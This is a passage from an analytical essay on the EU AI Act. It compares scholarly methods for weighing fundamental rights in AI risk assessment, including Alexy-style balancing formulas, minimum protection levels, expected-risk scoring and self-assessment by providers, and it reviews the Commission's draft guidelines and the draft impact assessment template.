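Novelli and colleagues suggest three uses for their method. The one they consider least feasible is for national authorities to reclassify systems case by case, with the Commission setting the abstract weights. Companies could also use the method to show that a system poses no significant risk, or to manage risks under Article 9. Article 6(3) of the final Act limits the scope for showing that a risk is insignificant. Risk management leaves more room for the method, since someone still has to decide which remaining risks are acceptable.

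### Balancing that produces rules

Novelli later took part in a project that relies less on numbers. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes "definitional balancing", which means resolving a conflict between rights and stating the conditions under which the solution holds, so that others can reuse it as a rule. The German Constitutional Court did something similar in the case of the accused person at risk of a stroke.

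The rule remains open to revision because Ferrigno and colleagues use defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds until new information defeats it. For example, a city might justify facial recognition by showing that it improves public safety and that no milder method would work. If later data revealed that the system was biased against minorities, this justification could fail, and the city would have to adjust the system or stop using it.

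Their main example is a university that uses AI to allocate scholarships. They compare three versions of the system:

| Version | Rights it promotes | Rights it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Students consent, and the university stores little data | Privacy, non-discrimination, dignity | None listed |
| No consent, but a transparent system that considers only low income | Social assistance | Privacy |
| No consent, but a transparent system that considers only academic performance | Merit | Privacy |

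The university then has to rank the rights for each version. It might decide that helping poor students justifies using their income data without consent, provided it discloses the criterion. Other universities could adopt the same rule. If the income records turned out to be wrong for many students from abroad, the rule would no longer justify the system for those students.

This method makes the reasons for a decision easier to see than a single quotient does, and it suits the impact assessments under Article 27, which also concern specific uses. Ferrigno and colleagues extend it to general-purpose AI, such as large language models, by assessing a range of possible uses separately. But the method records only whether a version promotes or harms a right, not how much. It records the same harm to privacy whether a university checks a student's income once or monitors the student's bank account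 for years. Unless assessors describe these as separate scenarios and rank the rights differently in each, they miss the differences of degree that matter most in Alexy's theory.

At the end of the method, Ferrigno and colleagues calculate a numerical score from the ranking to find the uses with the lowest legal risk. Each right's value is the number of rights in the ranking divided by the right's position, so in a ranking of two, the first has a value of 2 and the second a value of 1. Assessors add the values of the rights that prevail and subtract those of the rights that the system harms.

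The scholarship example does not rank the rights, but a ranking would decide the result. The version based on income scores 1 − 2 = −1 if privacy ranks above social assistance, and 2 − 1 = 1 if social assistance ranks first. The university would still have to justify the ranking by moral and legal argument. Adding up several scenarios creates another problem. The first right counts 2 in a ranking of two but 4 in a ranking of four, so a scenario with a longer list has more influence for no good reason. The sum also gives a rare use the same weight as a daily one.

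*Normative Risk Assessment in the AI Act* (Ferrigno, Billi and colleagues, 2025) develops DLRisk, a formal logic for this kind of assessment. The logic ranks rights, identifies facts that harm them and detects conflicts between rights, and is meant to explain each trade-off.

### Minimum levels of protection

Some rights may need a minimum level of protection that no benefit elsewhere can outweigh. *Tipping the Scales* (Araszkiewicz, Zurek and colleagues, 2025) includes such minimum levels in a mathematical model of balancing. Its example concerns air pollution, but regulators could apply the same structure to AI.

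In 2016 the regional parliament responsible for the Polish city of Kraków banned heating with coal and wood because of severe smog. Opponents argued that the ban violated property rights and equal treatment, but the courts upheld it. Araszkiewicz and colleagues compare the ban with two alternatives, using invented scores from 0 to 1 for how well each option satisfies four values:

| Value | Minimum | No limits | Compulsory filters | Ban |
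|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private property | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Equal rights | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Health | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Environment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Having no limits is ruled out because health and the environment fall below their minimums. For the other options, the model measures how far each value exceeds its minimum. It uses a logarithm so that a small improvement counts for more when a value is barely protected than when it is already well protected. This discourages solutions that serve one value very well but leave the others just above their minimums. The ban ranks first because it brings large gains for health and the environment, while filters leave the environment exactly at its minimum.

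The minimum levels resemble Poscher's idea of a guaranteed minimum for each right, and perhaps the essence of a right under Article 52(1) of the Charter. For biometric categorisation, a regulator could set a level of privacy below which no gain in public safety would justify the software. Araszkiewicz and colleagues suggest deriving the levels from past judgments or asking legal experts to set them. The choice of level can change which measures are lawful. If the minimum for private property were 0.75 instead of 0.6, the ban would fail and compulsory filters would be the only lawful option.

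### Whether assessors would agree

Araszkiewicz and colleagues assume a single decision-maker and leave disagreements between decision-makers to future work. Under the AI Act, many different companies and public bodies will assess similar systems, and small disagreements can have large effects. Suppose that two assessors use the scale of Novelli and colleagues and disagree only about the importance of privacy, which one rates as severe (4) and the other as moderate (2). When they assess a ban, the first obtains 4 and accepts the ban, while the second obtains 8 and rejects it.

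Assessors could also disagree about the risk matrix. Novelli and colleagues' matrix classifies a moderate harm with a likelihood of 20 to 40% as a limited risk, but they concede that someone else might classify it as high-risk. Comparing several independent assessors' scores for the same system would directly test how far they agree. Novelli and colleagues illustrate their method with examples but do not report such a test.

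Interviews with people who develop, use or study high-risk AI suggest that many in the field do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* (2025). This supports the call for a common method, though it does not favour balancing over any other. According to a summary of the agency's full report on BioDiritto, an Italian website on law and the life sciences, existing assessments are often fragmented and concentrate on matters such as data protection and technical questions. An assessor who considers only data protection would score a program that predicts reoffending differently from one who also considers equality and the right to a defence, even if both used the same formula.

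## Disputes over what the Act balances and who does the weighing

The proposals to assess AI risks by balancing assume that the AI Act leaves some of the weighing to companies and authorities. Scholars disagree about how much weighing the legislature has already done and whether it did it properly. They also disagree about whether a single score can express harms to different rights, and whether companies should assess the systems they want to sell.

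### Whether fixed categories are a defect

One objection to the Act's fixed categories starts from Alexy's distinction between rules and principles. In their 2022 paper *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, Araszkiewicz, Nalepa and Pałosz applied this distinction to the European Commission's original proposal. They argued that EU fundamental rights often have the structure of principles, and they expected most conflicts to arise between protecting these rights and promoting innovation. The draft had provisions supporting both aims. It required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for users to interpret the output, but it also stated that tests need not go beyond what a system's purpose requires. Some of a provider's duties, such as supplying instructions, were clear from the text, but others, such as how transparent a system must be, would become definite only when an authority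 or court balanced the competing values in a particular case.

Two years later, the same scholars judged the final text more harshly. In *The Artificial Intelligence Act. Taking normative imbalances seriously*, Araszkiewicz, Nalepa and Pałosz (2024) argue that the Act consists mainly of rules, while fundamental rights need balancing in context. In their view, the fundamental rights impact assessment does not solve this problem, because deployers have little case law to guide them, and the Commission's guidelines lack the authority of a judgment and cannot cover every use of AI. They add that the Act should be compared with a better law, so protecting rights better than no law at all is no defence.

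They also expect mistakes in both directions. A body that certifies high-risk systems could lose its status if it were too lenient, so it has a reason to demand too much. Providers may put more effort into qualifying for the exemption in Article 6(3) than into meeting the high-risk requirements. Nobody can test these predictions until the high-risk duties apply in December 2027.

Other critics object that the Act lacks a general risk-benefit analysis. They compare it with EU law on medical devices, which lets a manufacturer accept a risk if the benefits outweigh it. If an opaque program detects tumours more accurately than a transparent one, its maker can argue under those rules that the extra accuracy justifies the opacity. The AI Act requires sufficient transparency but does not specify whether better diagnoses can make up for less transparency.

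The text of the Act partly supports this criticism. The definition of risk leaves out benefits, and the exemption in Article 6(3) depends on risk alone. However, Article 7(2) requires the Commission to consider the size and likelihood of a system's benefits before it adds a use to the high-risk list. Article 9 also allows some risk to remain if it is "acceptable". Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, takes this to mean that a risk may stay high after mitigation if the potential benefits of AI justify it.

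### The balance that the legislature has already struck

Another answer to the critics is that the categories themselves result from balancing. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) interpret the Act as balancing in two steps. The first weighs the potential harm to rights against the system's purpose, which gives the risk the system would pose without regulation. The second weighs the reduction in risk from regulation against the burden on providers, deployers and authorities.

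Their main example of the first step is emotion recognition at work. Article 5 bans call centres from using software that detects anger in employees' voices to rate their performance. The safety exception might allow a chemical plant to use similar software to detect when a machine operator panics. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the intrusion is excessive in both kinds of case, but that a medical or safety purpose justifies placing the system in the high-risk category instead of banning it.

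Alexy's formula can represent this reasoning. If the software seriously interferes with employees' privacy (4) and a ban would only lightly restrict the call centre's business (1), the ban scores 1/4 and is justified, assuming equal abstract weights and reliability. On the same assumption, a ban that would seriously endanger workers at the plant (4) scores 4/4 = 1, a stalemate, so the legislature may choose whether to allow an exception.

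The same calculation shows a weakness of fixed exceptions. If it is merely plausible that detecting panic prevents accidents, that assumption has a reliability of ½. The result falls to (4 × ½) / 4 = ½, and privacy prevails. But the exception in Article 5 depends on why someone intends to use the software, and its wording does not mention how well the software works.

In the second step, the legislature chooses the lowest risk category that brings the risk down to an acceptable level. Suppose a system poses a risk of 8 without regulation and the acceptable level is 3. If the high-risk duties reduce the risk to 2, a ban is unnecessary. If they reduce it only to 5, the legislature has to ban the system. This resembles Alexy's test of necessity. However, Gasiola and colleagues give no formula for including the costs of regulation, so it is unclear when an effective measure would be too expensive.

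Czarnocki (2024), in *Between Rights, Interests, and Risk*, likewise describes the list of banned practices as a balance already struck by the legislature, whose democratic mandate makes it legitimate. Lawyers then only need to apply the rule by subsumption. Judges can still review the result. In 2014, for example, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive requiring telecommunications companies to store data about everyone's communications, because it went beyond what was strictly necessary.

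Czarnocki discusses Filippo Fontanelli, who prefers fixed rules written specifically for digital technology to balancing by courts. Fontanelli argues that online activity affects too many people for any balance to be acceptable to all of them. He also finds that the Court of Justice often fails to measure how serious an interference is or to examine alternatives. Czarnocki disagrees with him because the new EU laws are meant both to protect rights and to advance economic interests, so conflicts between the two will keep arising.

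The two-step interpretation explains the Act's structure well, but it does not show that the legislature struck the right balance. Novelli and colleagues object to legislators settling the balance in advance. The dispute depends on how much systems within one category differ. Gasiola and colleagues note that Article 8 adapts the high-risk requirements to a system's intended purpose. This helps a provider whose recruitment software is meant only for small offices, but it must still meet every requirement in some form.

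### Whether one score can combine different harms

The Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity without explaining how to combine them. The simplest method is expected risk, which multiplies the severity of each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results. If a system has a 30% chance of causing a harm of severity 1,000 and otherwise causes none, its expected risk is 0.3 × 1,000 = 300.

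This method can make a rare disaster look less important than a frequent nuisance, as two invented systems illustrate:

| System | Severity | Probability | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Police software that can cause a wrongful arrest | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |

If regulators classified every system with an expected risk above 4 as high-risk, they would regulate the chatbot and ignore the police software. Gasiola and colleagues suggest starting with severity instead. Regulators would first select the systems that could cause severe harm, for example those with a severity above 100, and estimate probabilities only for those. This would cover the police software but not the chatbot. Starting with a minimum probability of 10% would have the opposite effect.

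Gasiola and colleagues find this approach in the Act itself. Article 5 bans some practices regardless of how likely the harm is, and Annex III lists uses with potentially severe effects, which providers can exempt if the risk is not significant. The bans are better evidence than the exemption, because the four conditions in Article 6(3) mostly describe the system's task, such as preparatory work, rather than the probability of harm.

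Even the probability of harm depends on whether assessors consider one conversation or many. If a chatbot gives harmful advice in one of every 100,000 conversations, the risk in any single conversation is tiny, but the chance that it gives harmful advice at least once in a million independent conversations is above 99.99%.

The problem is harder when the rights being weighed are different. In 2021 the Commission acknowledged that it could not express the Act's effects on fundamental rights in money. Courts award damages for some violations. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man 400 euros for unlawfully transferring his personal data to another country. But such awards do not establish how much privacy is worth a given amount of free expression. Gasiola and colleagues propose ranking harms on a coarse scale instead, as Alexy does.

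A ranking avoids the need for a common unit, but it does not fit well with expected risk. Suppose one system has a 10% chance of causing a serious harm and another has a 30% chance of causing a moderate one. If serious counts as 4 and moderate as 2, the second system is riskier (0.6 against 0.4). If serious counts as 8, the first is riskier (0.8 against 0.6). Both scores for serious harm preserve the ranking, so the general objection to doing arithmetic on a ranking also applies to expected risk.

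Mantelero avoids adding up harms to different rights. He argues that a fundamental rights impact assessment must consider each relevant right specifically, in light of legal scholarship and case law. He bases this partly on experience with data protection impact assessments, which pay little attention to other rights. Averaging harms across rights can also hide the most serious one. If a credit-scoring program affected privacy, consumer protection and access to services at level 1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but non-discrimination at level 4, the average would be only 1.75.

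Mantelero also wrote the Commission's advice for EU-funded researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), which is not official EU guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method for these researchers uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights.

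Mantelero puts balancing afterwards. He rejects a pure comparison of risks and benefits, which would give economic interests the same status as rights. He argues that a high risk to a fundamental right is not acceptable merely because the technology is useful, though the ordinary proportionality test may still justify a necessary and proportionate restriction. He points out that Article 27, unlike Article 9, does not mention acceptable risk.

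Whether a system's purpose is weighed during the risk assessment or after it affects what a deployer reports. Under the interpretation of Gasiola and colleagues, a good purpose lowers a system's risk. A bank could report a moderate risk of discrimination because its program also prevents people from taking on too much debt. Under Mantelero's approach, the bank would have to report a high risk and then justify it. Article 3(2) supports Mantelero's approach because its definition of risk does not mention purposes. His approach also makes it easier for an authority to disagree with the bank's justification without repeating the whole assessment.

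### Whether any benefit can outweigh the bans

If rights set absolute limits, the bans in Article 5 are the most likely place to find them. Gasiola and colleagues argue that when a system affects the core of a right, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose. But they accept that a very low probability of harm may move such a system from the banned category to the high-risk one, so the limit depends on probability and is not absolute.

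The Act's wording supports this view. The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so. The bans on emotion recognition, live facial recognition and social scoring also contain exceptions or qualifications. The ban on untargeted scraping of facial images comes closest to an absolute limit, because the Act makes no exception for a good purpose or a small risk.

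Even this ban may result from balancing. In Alexy's theory, a legislature can weigh two principles and then issue a rule without exceptions, so readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether the legislature thought any benefit could outweigh the harm. The preamble to the 2026 amendment offers some evidence of balancing, since the European Parliament and Council apparently felt a need to justify even the new bans on sexual abuse material and intimate images as proportionate.

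### Companies' incentive to underrate risk

Providers apply the exemption in Article 6(3) themselves, and a system in a lower category is cheaper to sell. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose the definitions and measurements that make their systems look safest. A provider could report the risk per conversation instead of per year, or collect very little data. If a recruitment program treats one applicant in ten unfairly, a provider that tests it on 20 applicants has a 12% chance of finding no unfair treatment. A provider that counts only observed harms could then report a zero probability of harm.

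To prevent this, Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. A provider could also use the upper end of the plausible range, which would still be well above zero after only 20 tests. This would encourage companies to collect more data, though small firms would find the extra testing hardest to afford.

The best argument for self-assessment is that providers know their systems better than any authority does, deployers know how they intend to use them, and authorities would struggle to examine every recruitment or credit-scoring program before it reached the market. But Mantelero notes that deployers cannot properly assess the impact on rights without information from the provider, and that the Act does not clearly require providers to disclose their own assessment of that impact.

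### Reasons that others can challenge

Czarnocki calls risk assessment a private form of balancing because a company decides how far to protect other people's rights. He uses Alexy's idea of law as a rational discourse to explain when such decisions are legitimate. On this view, anyone who makes a legal decision claims that it is right and must support that claim with reasons that others can examine. He therefore does not object to discretion in balancing, as long as the reasons are transparent, the decision-makers are accountable and others can challenge the decision.

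Courts generally meet these conditions better than companies. The parties in the Titanic case could read why the judges considered the word "cripple" a serious violation, but a job applicant has no comparable access to a provider's reasons for exempting its software. Article 85 of the Act lets anyone complain to an authority, and Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. But Article 86 does not cover systems that providers have exempted, so a wrong classification also makes it harder for the people affected to discover the mistake.

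Among other remedies, Araszkiewicz and colleagues propose expanding regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision, to include simulated cases about fundamental rights. Participants would act out how affected people and authorities might respond. Each member state must have at least one sandbox by August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Simulations could reveal problems before anyone suffers harm, but they depend on how well the organisers understand the people affected.

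Expert court panels with fast procedures would deal with violations involving high-risk systems. They fit Czarnocki's conditions best because they would produce reasoned judgments and so build the case law that deployers now lack, but they would usually act only after a violation. Araszkiewicz and colleagues also recommend negotiation and mediation to reduce excessive demands on companies. However, confidential settlements would give other companies and the public no reasons to examine, and the people whose rights are at stake might not take part.

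### What the official methods say about weighing

Official methods could limit companies' freedom to choose convenient measurements. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the Catalan data protection authority has released a free tool that scores each affected right on four levels of risk. The Commission has also published two draft documents that will affect many more companies.

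The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that providers assess their own systems under the supervision of national authorities. Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising promotes them. It also cannot split a high-risk system into smaller parts to avoid the classification, as the law firm Freshfields explains. But the draft's general principles provide no method for weighing harms against benefits. The guidelines are not binding, although the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow them. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

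The other document is a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that deployers will have to use the final version and send the results to the authorities. The template follows the structure of Article 27(1), which does not require information about a system's benefits. Deployers may therefore describe the harms in detail without explaining why the purpose justifies them. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, so it could still add a question about that justification.

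Technical standards are less likely to settle the matter. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Mantelero doubts that a fixed procedure could capture effects on fundamental rights, because the effects vary with the technology, the context and the people affected.
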